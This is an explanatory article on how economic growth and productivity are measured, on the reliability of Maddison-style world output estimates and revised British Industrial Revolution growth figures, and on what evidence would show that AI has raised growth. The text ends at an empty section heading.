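# Economic growth in the Industrial Revolution and whether AI has raised growth so far

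## What growth rates measure and what would count as an acceleration

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces. World output grew by a small fraction of one per cent a year before about 1800 and by several per cent a year in the twentieth century. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain became the first country to move from near-zero to sustained growth in income per person, a change economists call the take-off. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause another rise in growth of similar size. People who disagree about whether AI has already begun to do so are often using different official statistics, or comparing the same one with different periods.

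### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, so a loaf of bread is included but the flour used to make it is not. The glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figures, also describes GDP as value added, meaning everything that industry and government produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. Real GDP removes price changes, so a year in which only prices rose shows no growth.

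The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports quarterly growth as an annualised rate, which is how much output would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. If output rises by 1 per cent in three months, the published figure is 4.1 per cent, even if output then stays flat for the rest of the year.

GDP per person is real GDP divided by population, and it is the usual measure of average income over long periods. It can grow because people produce more per hour or because they work more hours per head (OECD, 2019). Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, so it isolates the first of these.

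This ratio is calculated in more than one way. The headline US series covers only the business sector. According to *Productivity Measures*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, it leaves out government, private households and non-profit institutions because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn. Output estimated this way will show little or no productivity growth, whatever actually happens. The OECD (2021) instead divides the whole of GDP by all hours worked, so its figure for US productivity growth can differ from the headline one without either being wrong.

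Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which some agencies call multifactor productivity, is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not account for. Capital here means things like equipment, buildings and software, not money in the bank.

A hypothetical economy shows how much these measures can differ. On an island of 1,000 people, owners of capital receive a third of all income and workers receive the rest.

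| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| Hours worked | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 | 2% |
| Capital | $150m | $157.5m | 5% |
| Real GDP | $50m | $52m | 4% |
| GDP per person | $50,000 | $51,485 | 3% |
| Labour productivity (GDP per hour) | $50.00 | $50.98 | 2% |
| TFP (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 101 | 1% |

The island grew by 4, 3, 2 or 1 per cent, depending on the measure. GDP grew by 4 per cent, but one point of that came from a larger population and another from longer hours per person. Output per hour therefore grew by 2 per cent. Half of that came from extra capital, which leaves 1 per cent growth in total factor productivity (TFP). These measures also differ in real economies, and sometimes one rises while another falls. The OECD (2026) reports that labour productivity across its members rose by 1.2 per cent in 2024, while TFP in the 21 countries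 with data fell by about 0.3 per cent a year on average in 2023–24.

### Growth accounting

The TFP figure for the island comes from growth accounting, the method that splits output growth into contributions from capital, labour and TFP:

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + TFP growth

Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, calls this the key equation of the method. It follows from assuming that output equals A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is how productively the economy combines them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the yearly change in each variable's logarithm is approximately its growth rate. The growth rate of A is TFP growth.

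The number α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. Nobody can observe it directly, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics infers it by assuming that doubling all inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale) and that markets are perfectly competitive. Each input then earns what it adds to production, so α equals capital's share of total costs. On the island α is one third. Capital contributed a third of its 5 per cent growth and labour two thirds of its 2 per cent growth, for a total of 3 per cent. Output grew by 4 per cent, so TFP growth was 1 per cent.

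Subtracting labour growth from both sides gives a version for output per hour:

labour productivity growth = α × (capital growth − labour growth) + TFP growth

The difference in brackets is capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked, and it matters a good deal for AI. Suppose the islanders had bought many servers, so that capital grew by 8 per cent instead of 5, with TFP growth still at 1 per cent. GDP would have grown by 5 per cent and labour productivity by 3. Growth in output per hour would have accelerated with no change in TFP growth. That acceleration would be real, because workers with more equipment produce more. But the islanders had to pay for the equipment, whereas a rise in TFP yields more output from the same inputs. The OECD also separates computers, software and telecommunications equipment from all other capital, which shows how much of a rise came from that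 kind of investment.

TFP gets so much attention because, according to the Banque de France, growth accounts attribute to it most of the growth of industrialised countries in the twentieth century. Statisticians measure output, capital and hours, but they don't measure TFP directly. They calculate it as the part of output growth that capital and hours don't explain. The encyclopedia entry *Growth Accounting* credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with calling this residual a "measure of our ignorance".

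The residual, total factor productivity (TFP), reflects more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also lists economies of scale, better management, and the movement of resources to more productive uses. Better-educated workers raise the residual too, unless statisticians adjust for them. The BLS makes this adjustment in its TFP estimates. Its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* describes sorting the workers in each detailed industry into 192 groups by age, sex, education and type of employment. The OECD's estimates use plain hours, so more schooling shows up there as TFP.

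Demand can also affect the residual. If the assumptions of competition and constant returns held, a surge in customers' spending would leave TFP unchanged, because it doesn't change how firms produce. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, whose title refers to Robert Solow, the method's founder, tested this prediction and found that it fails in a great many industries. The paper attributes this mainly to firms having market power and becoming more efficient as they grow. An investment boom could therefore raise measured TFP before the new equipment has improved how firms produce.

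Measurement error can also distort TFP growth. If the island's capital had really grown by 2 per cent and not 5, its TFP growth would have been 2 per cent, double the published figure. Such errors are a particular worry with a new technology, because much of firms' investment in it goes into reorganisation and know-how that the accounts miss. This produces the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity is first below and later above its true level.

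### Compounding, and two meanings of "a rise of similar size"

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that includes earlier increases. An economy growing at an annual rate g, expressed as a fraction, doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Dividing 70 by the rate in per cent gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 100 years |
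|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.10 times | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 times | 7.2 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.63 times | 132 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 times | 13,781 times |

Small differences in annual growth therefore become large over a lifetime, but they are hard to notice at first. After a decade, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year is only about a tenth larger than one growing at 1 per cent.

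A change in a growth rate can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the old rate, and the two are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), which the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group, puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 per cent since mid-2022. That is a rise of 0.7 percentage points, or 47 per cent of the earlier rate. If it lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 per cent higher than otherwise. Syverson himself writes of AI raising productivity growth "by 5 to 10 percent per year", though the context makes plain that he means percentage points. Read literally, a 10 per cent increase would raise a growth rate of 2 per cent to only 2.2 per cent.

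The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has the same ambiguity. Suppose growth once rose from 0.1 to 2 per cent a year. That is a rise of 1.9 percentage points, and a second rise of that size would bring growth to about 4 per cent, with output doubling every 18 years. It is also a twentyfold rise, and a second one would bring growth to 40 per cent, with output doubling about every two years. Rich economies have at times grown at around 4 per cent a year, but no large economy has ever sustained 40 per cent.

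### A higher level or a higher growth rate

An invention can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow permanently faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. Better lighting made work safer and easier, and output per hour grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, growth returned to its earlier rate, though output per hour stayed higher than it would have been without the light bulb.

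While a technology is still being adopted, nobody can tell from the growth rate alone whether a rise in growth is temporary or lasting. Suppose two economies both speed up from 2 to 3 per cent growth a year. Their growth statistics are identical for the first ten years, after which each economy is about 10 per cent larger than it would have been at 2 per cent. The first then returns to 2 per cent growth, while the second continues at 3 per cent. Fifty years after the start, the first is still about 10 per cent larger than it would have been, and the second is 63 per cent larger.

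One prominent forecast is that AI will mostly raise the level of GDP, with little lasting effect on its growth rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. Once adoption is complete, growth falls back almost to trend (the underlying rate once booms, slumps and noise are smoothed out). It stays 0.04 percentage points a year higher because the industries most exposed to AI, whose productivity grows faster anyway, become a larger part of the economy. The modellers warn that these projections rest on limited early data.

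A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, spreads to most sectors and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Baily and colleagues explain why such a technology raises growth for longer than the light bulb did: it brings a series of overlapping advances, each of which raises growth temporarily. The electric dynamo, for example, saved energy in existing factories, then allowed firms to lay out their factories differently. Baily and colleagues treat inventions that make research itself more productive, such as the compound microscope, as a separate category that can raise growth for longer still.

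They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the marks of both. That is a reason to expect a large eventual effect, but we can infer little from it about the pace. They also point out that the existing trend already includes the effects of earlier waves of information technology, so AI might only take over from them and keep growth where it was.

### Four claims that need different evidence

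Someone who says that AI has raised growth may mean that growth has risen, that it has risen above its historical average, that AI caused the rise, or that the rise will last. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether growth has risen depends on which periods are compared and how long the faster growth must last to count. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) sets an explicit test. Growth in GDP per person must rise by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5 per cent a year, and the faster growth must last at least eight years. Output must also end up above its earlier peak, which rules out recoveries from a slump. Britain's Industrial Revolution would fail this test because growth in GDP per person never came near 3.5 per cent a year during it, and an acceleration that began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could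 not pass before 2030. Most of the current argument is about much smaller changes over much shorter periods.

It is harder to show that growth has risen above its historical average than to show that it has risen at all, because growth that picks up after a weak decade may only be returning to normal. US productivity growth was weak in the 2010s and has been faster since, but it is close to its average since 1947.

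Showing that AI caused a change in growth requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Growth accounting cannot supply that comparison, because the residual does not show where it came from. Growth can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and it can stay flat while AI adds to it if something else lowers it by the same amount. The OECD suggests that something similar may have happened in 2024, when productivity rose in 29 member countries despite skill shortages and geopolitical tension. That is possible, but the rise is weak evidence that AI contributed, because many other things could have offset the shortages and tension. TFP, where one would hope to see AI's effect, was also falling on average.

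Even eight years of fast growth has been a weak sign of more to come. Hausmann and colleagues found 83 such accelerations between 1957 and 1992 and could follow 69 of them long enough to see what came next. In 37 cases, just over half, growth stayed at 2 per cent or more over the following decade. In 16 it dropped below that, and in another 16 income per person shrank.

A flat growth rate today would not rule out an acceleration from AI, because general-purpose technologies take time to visibly affect economy-wide productivity growth. This lag is measured from a technology's first commercial use, so its length depends heavily on the chosen start date. AI has had four years counting from the release of ChatGPT, but well over a decade counting from the voice assistants and machine-learning products that companies were already selling in the early 2010s. The earlier start date would make the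 absence of a clear effect considerably stronger evidence against an acceleration.

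## World output since the year 1

Most figures for world economic growth before 1950 derive from the work of Angus Maddison, an economist who spent decades assembling estimates of population and GDP for countries worldwide. In March 2010, close colleagues set up the Maddison Project to continue this work, as Bolt and van Zanden recount in *The Maddison Project* (2014). The latest version, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries and runs to 2022.

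Some of the estimates come from official statistics and others are educated guesses, but both appear in the same tables with the same number of decimal places. How certain it is that growth changed at a given date therefore depends partly on how researchers made the estimates before and after it.

### From national accounts to guesswork

The estimates for the years since about 1950 come mainly from national accounts, the official statistics on output, spending and income. Before the Second World War only ten countries had official estimates of national income, and Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, considered none of those estimates suitable. Scholars following the economist Simon Kuznets have since reconstructed accounts for earlier years from censuses of production and employment, tax records, trade statistics, wages and prices.

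Where records of output don't exist, historians often start from wages. Wages and food prices indicate how much food people could afford, and so roughly how much farmers produced. The share of people living in towns gives some indication of output in the rest of the economy, because towns can only grow if farmers produce more than they eat. In Western Europe this share rose from almost nothing in the year 1000 to 10.6 per cent in 1800, counting towns of more than 10,000 people. In China it rose from 3 to 3.8 per cent. Maddison used these figures to support the view, which some historians dispute, that Western Europe was well ahead of China by 1800.

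Wages alone can be badly misleading. In one well-known series, the real wages of building workers in southern England fell by 60 per cent between 1500 and 1800. Maddison objected that building workers were only about 5 per cent of the workforce, and that most people in farming ate what they grew, which protected them from rising food prices. The series also had no wage data for 82 of those years.

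For most of the world before 1820, even this kind of evidence is missing. Maddison took the best available population figure and multiplied it by an assumed income per person, usually not far above subsistence, the least that people can live on. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden put subsistence at $350 to $400 a year in 1990 international dollars, the unit Maddison used. Each of these dollars buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in 1990.

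The assumptions are easy to see in Maddison's tables. Dividing output by population gives between $400 and $450 per person for every region of the world in both the year 1 and the year 1000. China's income per person is exactly $600 in 1300, 1400, 1500 and 1820. In *The World Economy*, the 2001 book that preceded these tables, Maddison assumed that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820. For Canada, Australia and New Zealand, he assumed a constant $400 in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

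The stagnation of average income in the first millennium is mostly an assumption. Newer research has changed some later figures. Two independent teams found that income per person in China fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. But Bolt and van Zanden concluded in a 2014 survey that recent work had confirmed Maddison's estimates of income levels in Asia.

Population figures are better than output figures, though still rough. Chinese officials kept population registers for more than 2,000 years to collect taxes, and historians have reconstructed England's population year by year back to 1541.

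In their OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden grade the GDP estimates for eight world regions. A 1 means an official statistical agency produced the estimate, and a 4 means researchers pieced it together from proxies. For 1820, five regions get a 4 and the other three get a 3. By 1950 every region gets a 1, but the grade reflects who made the estimate, not how accurate it is. Bolt and van Zanden consider the figures for sub-Saharan Africa comparatively weak throughout the second half of the twentieth century.

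### Growth by period

The table gives average growth in per cent a year. All rows but the last come from Maddison's 2003 tables, with GDP per person calculated from his totals for output and population. The last row uses Bolt and van Zanden's newer estimates, which are in 2011 dollars and give a world figure only for income per person.

| Period | World GDP | World population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
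| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1820–70 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 1913–50 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1950–73 | 4.90 | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| 2000–16 | – | – | 2.49 |

Before 1820 the world economy grew mainly because population grew. Between 1000 and 1820 output rose about sixfold, while population rose almost fourfold and income per person by only about half. Between 1820 and 2001 population grew another sixfold, but income per person grew ninefold. The 2023 release of the database extends the data to 2020. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), world income per person rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, or about 1.3 per cent a year.

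Growth varied widely around that average. The growth rate of income per person rose about tenfold after 1820 and more than doubled again after 1870. It fell in the period that included the two world wars and the Depression, then peaked at 2.9 per cent a year in 1950–73. Total output grew by 4.9 per cent a year in that period, fast enough to double in about 14 years, compared with more than two centuries at the 1500–1820 rate.

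Growth has been lower since 1973, though not in every decade. In Bolt and van Zanden's estimates, world income per person grew by 2.9 per cent a year in 2000–10, about as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s, before slowing to 1.8 per cent in 2010–16. Some of the fast growth in the 2000s may result from the way they combined two sets of prices.

### Frontier growth and catch-up

The world growth rate combines two processes. Countries at the technological frontier, where firms already use the most productive methods known, grow mostly by finding better ones. Poorer countries can also copy methods that work elsewhere, and this catch-up growth can be much faster. The United States has been the frontier economy since it overtook Britain, which Bolt and van Zanden date to around 1880.

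Their figures for income per person imply the following growth rates, in per cent a year:

| | 1950–70 | 1970–90 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Western Europe | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 8.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| China | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| World | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Much of the postwar boom came from other countries catching up with the United States. Japan's income per person rose from 20 per cent of the US level in 1950 to 65 per cent in 1970. As Western Europe and Japan ran out of American methods to copy, their growth slowed, and world growth fell by almost half even though US growth barely changed. Slumps elsewhere, including "lost decades" in sub-Saharan Africa and poor growth in Latin America, added to the fall.

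After 1990, US growth dropped by about a third while world growth picked up, largely because China and other poor countries were growing fast. The world rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly technology is advancing. If AI raised US growth while China's catch-up growth slowed, world growth might not rise.

Average growth also depends on whether countries are weighted by output or by population. Suppose the world had two countries with equal populations. People in the rich country earn $40,000 each, and their income grows by 1.5 per cent a year. People in the poor country earn $10,000 each, and their income grows by 6 per cent. World income per person grows by 2.4 per cent, because the rich country produces four fifths of the output. Weighting the two growth rates by population instead gives an average of 3.75 per cent.

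Bolt and van Zanden calculate the world's average growth in output per person in two ways. Weighted by output, growth was fastest in the 1960s, at 3.1 per cent a year. Weighted by population, which better reflects growth in the typical person's country, it was fastest in 2000–10, at 4.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent in the 1960s. In 1870–1900, growth was higher weighted by output (1.3 per cent) than by population (0.7 per cent), because rich countries were pulling ahead.

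### How the choice of prices changes early incomes

Adding up the output of different countries requires a common set of prices. Converting output at market exchange rates makes poor countries look poorer than they are, because things that countries don't trade, like housing and many services, tend to be cheaper there. Statisticians instead compare what the same goods cost in each country and calculate purchasing power parities, which are conversion rates that account for these price differences.

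Maddison compared countries' incomes in a single benchmark year, 1990, then worked backwards using each country's own growth rates. Switching to a 2011 benchmark multiplies all of a country's income figures by the same factor. The country's growth rate stays the same, but its weight in the world total changes, and so does the estimate of world growth.

Changing the price benchmark can have only a small effect on estimates of world growth. Chinese prices rose relative to American ones between 1990 and 2011, so China's income per person is 23 per cent lower with the 2011 benchmark than with the 1990 one. Applying that cut to Maddison's tables would lower world output by 7.6 per cent in 1820, when China produced a third of it, but by only 2.8 per cent in 2001. Annual world growth between those years would be about 0.03 percentage points higher. That is small for the modern period, but it would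 be more than half of the annual growth in income per person that Maddison estimated for 1500–1820.

Estimates for individual countries can change much more. With the 2011 benchmark, Iraq ranks as the richest country in the world in 1820. Very high oil prices in 2011 inflated Iraq's income relative to other countries', and working backwards from that figure overstated its income in 1820, when oil was irrelevant.

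A single modern comparison of incomes between countries becomes unreliable over a century because what people buy, and what it costs, changes so much. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) therefore used several benchmarks, including comparisons that historians have made for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Swiss income per person in 1872 was 67 per cent of the American level with several benchmarks, but over 150 per cent when they worked backwards from 2011 alone. Both series agree in 2011, so their estimates of Swiss growth relative to the United States differ by about 0.6 percentage points a year over 139 years. Bolt and colleagues recommended the series with several benchmarks for comparing income levels and the series based on 2011 alone for growth rates.

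Later versions of the database went back to Maddison's 1990 benchmark. Bolt and van Zanden had compared it with two alternatives, the 2011 benchmark and a mix of several benchmarks. The 1990 benchmark best matched independent comparisons of countries' incomes before 1940, with an R² of 0.65 (a perfect match would be 1), against about 0.57 for the other two. It also produced the fewest estimates of income below subsistence, which is possible in a famine or civil war but not for long. There were 184 such estimates, compared with 312 for the 2011 benchmark and 386 for the mix.

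The database doesn't use 1990 prices throughout, however. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) kept the 1990 benchmark for earlier years but used the 2011 one after 1990. They also added a comparison of the United States and Britain from around 1909. In the OECD chapter, which uses the same combination, they adjusted countries' growth rates between 1990 and 2011 to make each series fit both benchmarks. World growth of 2.4 per cent a year in 1990–2010 therefore partly reflects the difference between two price surveys, not just growth in output.

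### Does the standard series overstate growth after 1950?

Guthmann (2025), in *On the measurement of growth over the long run*, thinks it does, at least compared with growth before 1950. The article appeared in the journal of the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Guthmann's main complaint is that historians and modern statistical offices calculate real GDP differently, but the standard series join their results as if they were the same thing.

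Guthmann illustrates the problem with an imaginary economy that produces food and manufactured goods. Productivity grows by 1 per cent a year in food and 5 per cent in manufacturing, so manufactured goods get cheaper relative to food. Measured GDP growth over 30 years depends on which prices statisticians use to value the same output. If they use the prices of the first year, when manufactured goods were expensive, GDP grows by 4.85 per cent a year. If they use later prices and change them every ten years, it grows by 3.86 per cent. Updating prices every year gives 4.12 per cent, or 4.49 per cent if they also count improvements in the quality of goods, as US statisticians do.

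Gaps of this size also occur in real series. US GDP grew by 3.61 per cent a year between 1929 and 1957 according to the official accounts, but by 2.95 per cent according to the economist John Kendrick's reconstruction.

To make the two kinds of series comparable, Guthmann looks at years that both cover. If the official series grew faster in those years, he scales down its growth in all later years by the same proportion. For Britain this cuts growth after 1948 by about 19 per cent. He then uses Britain as the benchmark for another 56 economies, linking them to it through income comparisons from several dates. Using the United States as the benchmark gives similar results.

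In Guthmann's corrected series, world income per person grew by 1.07 per cent a year in 1870–1950 and 1.80 per cent in 1950–2019. In the 2020 version of the Maddison Project, the rates are 1.01 and 2.22 per cent. Over the 69 years after 1950, income rose to about 3.4 times its 1950 level in Guthmann's series and 4.5 times in the Maddison Project's. Growth after 1950 was about twice as fast as in 1820–1950 in Guthmann's estimates and 2.6 times as fast in the Maddison Project's.

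The problem is real, but the size of the correction is much less certain. The historical series for Britain ends in 1965, so the cut to growth over the following 55 years is based on only 17 years of overlap. The gap between the two methods in the 1950s may have changed after statisticians began measuring prices and quality differently. Guthmann also checked the British results against labour earnings and against GDP adjusted with consumer prices. These checks put growth in income per person since 1948 at 1.7 to 1.9 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent in the corrected series, so the correction may be somewhat too large.

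Making the series consistent also doesn't show which part was wrong. If modern methods are better, the estimates of earlier growth should be raised and the recent ones left alone. The step up around 1950 would be smaller whether the earlier estimates were raised or the recent ones lowered.

### Which conclusions hold up

We can safely conclude that income grew very slowly before 1820, even though Maddison guessed most of the numbers. People can't live below subsistence for long, so average income in the year 1 can't have been much less than $400. By 1820 it was about $670. Going from $400 to $670 over that period takes growth of only 0.03 per cent a year, and even if the true figure for 1820 were twice as high, the rate would be less than 0.07 per cent. But this argument covers only the average growth rate over eighteen centuries. Incomes may have risen and fallen a good deal in between,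 so curves that researchers fit to the early estimates partly reflect Maddison's assumptions.

The nineteenth-century upturn also appears in every version of the data, but its date is less clear. Tables often start a new period in 1820 because it is the first year with estimates for every major region, not because the world economy changed that year. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, world income per person grew by 0.14 per cent a year in 1820–50 and 1.0 per cent a year in 1850–70. That would put the world's acceleration around the middle of the century, well after Britain's Industrial Revolution had begun.

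In Guthmann's corrected series, growth in world income per person still peaks in 1950–70, at 2.5 per cent a year. It falls to 1.3 per cent in 1970–90 and rises to 1.6 per cent in 1990–2010. The recovery after 1990 is much weaker than in Bolt and van Zanden's estimates, which somewhat strengthens the case that growth has slowed since the peak.

Growth in income per person rose from almost nothing before 1820 to about 1.8 or 2.2 per cent a year after 1950, so estimates of the increase in percentage points are fairly close. The multiple by which growth rose is hardly known, because growth of 1.8 per cent is 60 times as fast as 0.03 per cent but only 26 times as fast as 0.07 per cent, and the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish those two early rates. A forecast that AI will multiply growth as much as industrialisation did therefore relies on one of the least certain numbers in the data.

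## British growth during the Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised first, and historians can estimate its output year by year back to 1270 from its records. Between about 1760 and 1830 British firms mechanised cotton spinning, largely switched from charcoal to coke for smelting iron, and adopted better steam engines. Most economic historians now think that output per person grew slowly until the 1820s, and by only about 1 per cent a year for the rest of the century. Until the 1980s most thought that growth in the whole economy had jumped as industry mechanised.

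### How the estimates came down

The older view relied on a 1962 book by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. In 1981 Charles Feinstein used its figures to calculate that output grew by 2.7 per cent a year in 1801–30. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.3 per cent a year, more than six times as fast as in the previous four decades.

Deane and Cole estimated national income in pounds for a few benchmark years, then divided by a price index to get real income. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that their index was unsuitable and made growth look too fast, according to Antràs and Voth (2000) in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*. Suppose, for example, that income in pounds rises by a fifth over 30 years while prices fall by a fifth. Real income then rises by half (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5), or 1.4 per cent a year. If the index wrongly shows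 prices falling by two fifths, real income appears to double (1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2), which is 2.3 per cent a year.

In 1982 Knick Harley found a different error in the standard index of industrial production, which gave far too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing large industry. For example, if cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and all other industrial output by 1 per cent, total industrial output grows by 1.7 per cent when cotton has a weight of 10 per cent, but by 2.75 per cent when its weight is 25 per cent.

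Crafts and Harley combined their corrections in 1992, and their estimates became the new standard. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) updated them with newer data. The table shows successive growth estimates in per cent a year. The dates differ by a year or so between studies, and the last row averages two shorter periods to cover 1760–1800.

| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1801–31 | TFP, 1760–1800 | TFP, 1801–31 |
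|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, 1981 (from Deane and Cole) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Crafts, 2019 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the revision is to the figures for the years after 1800. Even by the old figures, productivity grew slowly in the first 40 years of the Industrial Revolution.

Some of the fall in estimated TFP growth came from a change of method. In 1985 Crafts counted land as an input alongside capital and labour. In 1992 Crafts and Harley left it out and gave more weight to capital, which was growing faster than land. Antràs and Voth calculate that including land would have raised the 1992 estimate for 1801–31 from 0.35 to 0.50 per cent.

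The lower growth estimates also imply that Britain was richer to begin with. If output in 1830 is held fixed, growth of 1.62 per cent a year instead of 2.7 implies that output in 1800 was about 37 per cent higher than the old figures suggested. Some of the growth that historians had placed in the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

### An annual series from 1270

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published annual estimates of output for England from 1270 and for Great Britain from 1700. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) set out an earlier version. The researchers added up the output of farming, industry and services. For crops they multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, using medieval manor accounts for the earliest period, then lists of the goods farmers left at death, then farm accounts. For industry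 before 1700 they used evidence such as woollen cloth exports, the number of working blast furnaces and duties on tin. Their estimates for services rely more on assumptions, for example that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population, which rules out growth per person in those activities.

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives these average growth rates from the 2015 series, in per cent a year:

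| Period | Population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| of which 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| 1850s–1870 | 1.54 | 0.58 |

GDP per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the second half of the seventeenth. It had also grown by 0.76 per cent a year in the half-century after the Black Death reached England in 1348. But population was falling in both earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each person. After 1800, for the first time, income per person rose while population grew by more than 1 per cent a year.

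Broadberry also points out that years of falling income became rarer and milder in Britain. In Italy and Spain, growth kept giving way to decline, and income per person in 1800 was little higher than in 1300. Britain kept most of its gains, so part of its success came from its economy shrinking less often.

The 2015 series agrees well with Crafts and Harley's estimates for the Industrial Revolution, but it's only a partial check on them. For industry after 1700, Broadberry and his co-authors added some new series to Crafts and Harley's index, so an error in that index would affect both sets of estimates.

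The margins of error are also large compared with the growth rates. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) describes Feinstein's grading scheme, in which even "good" historical figures may be wrong by 5 to 15 per cent either way. If the estimate of output were 5 per cent too high for 1800 and 5 per cent too low for 1830, measured growth between those years would be 0.3 percentage points a year too low. The actual error in growth is probably smaller, because the same methods tend to produce errors in the same direction at both dates.

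### Output per hour and TFP

Crafts combined the new output series with estimates of capital and hours worked. The results, in per cent a year, are:

| Period | Output | Capital | Hours worked | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–30 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
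| 1830–56 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–73 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

In the row for 1800–30, capital's share of income was 0.4, so growth in capital contributed 0.4 × 1.59 = 0.64 points and growth in hours contributed 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.80. Subtracting both from output growth of 1.62 leaves TFP growth of about 0.19. Feinstein's calculation for 1801–30 was 2.7 − 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.3. Replacing only the output figure with the new one gives 0.22, so the revision to output accounts for nearly all of the fall in estimated TFP growth.

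The row for 1830–56 contains an error. Output growth of 2.36 less hours growth of 1.15 is 1.21, not 1.11. If the output figure is right, TFP growth was 0.56 per cent, not 0.46.

Labour productivity grew more slowly in 1800–30 than in the two decades before. It grew fastest in 1856–73, about a century after the first famous inventions. Output grew at practically the same rate in 1830–56 and 1856–73, but labour productivity growth nearly doubled because hours worked grew much more slowly in the later period. The 1856–73 peak therefore depends on the data for hours.

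Crafts describes those data as "not very reliable", particularly for the earlier years. Hans-Joachim Voth's alternative estimates show working hours rising considerably between 1760 and 1800. By his estimates, output per hour fell during the first 40 years of the Industrial Revolution, even though total output grew.

New data have also changed estimates of TFP growth at the end of the period. Older estimates showed no growth between 1899 and 1913, which historians took as a sign that British industry was failing. Newer ones show growth of 0.42 per cent a year, more than twice the rate in 1800–30.

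### Trend growth in GDP per person

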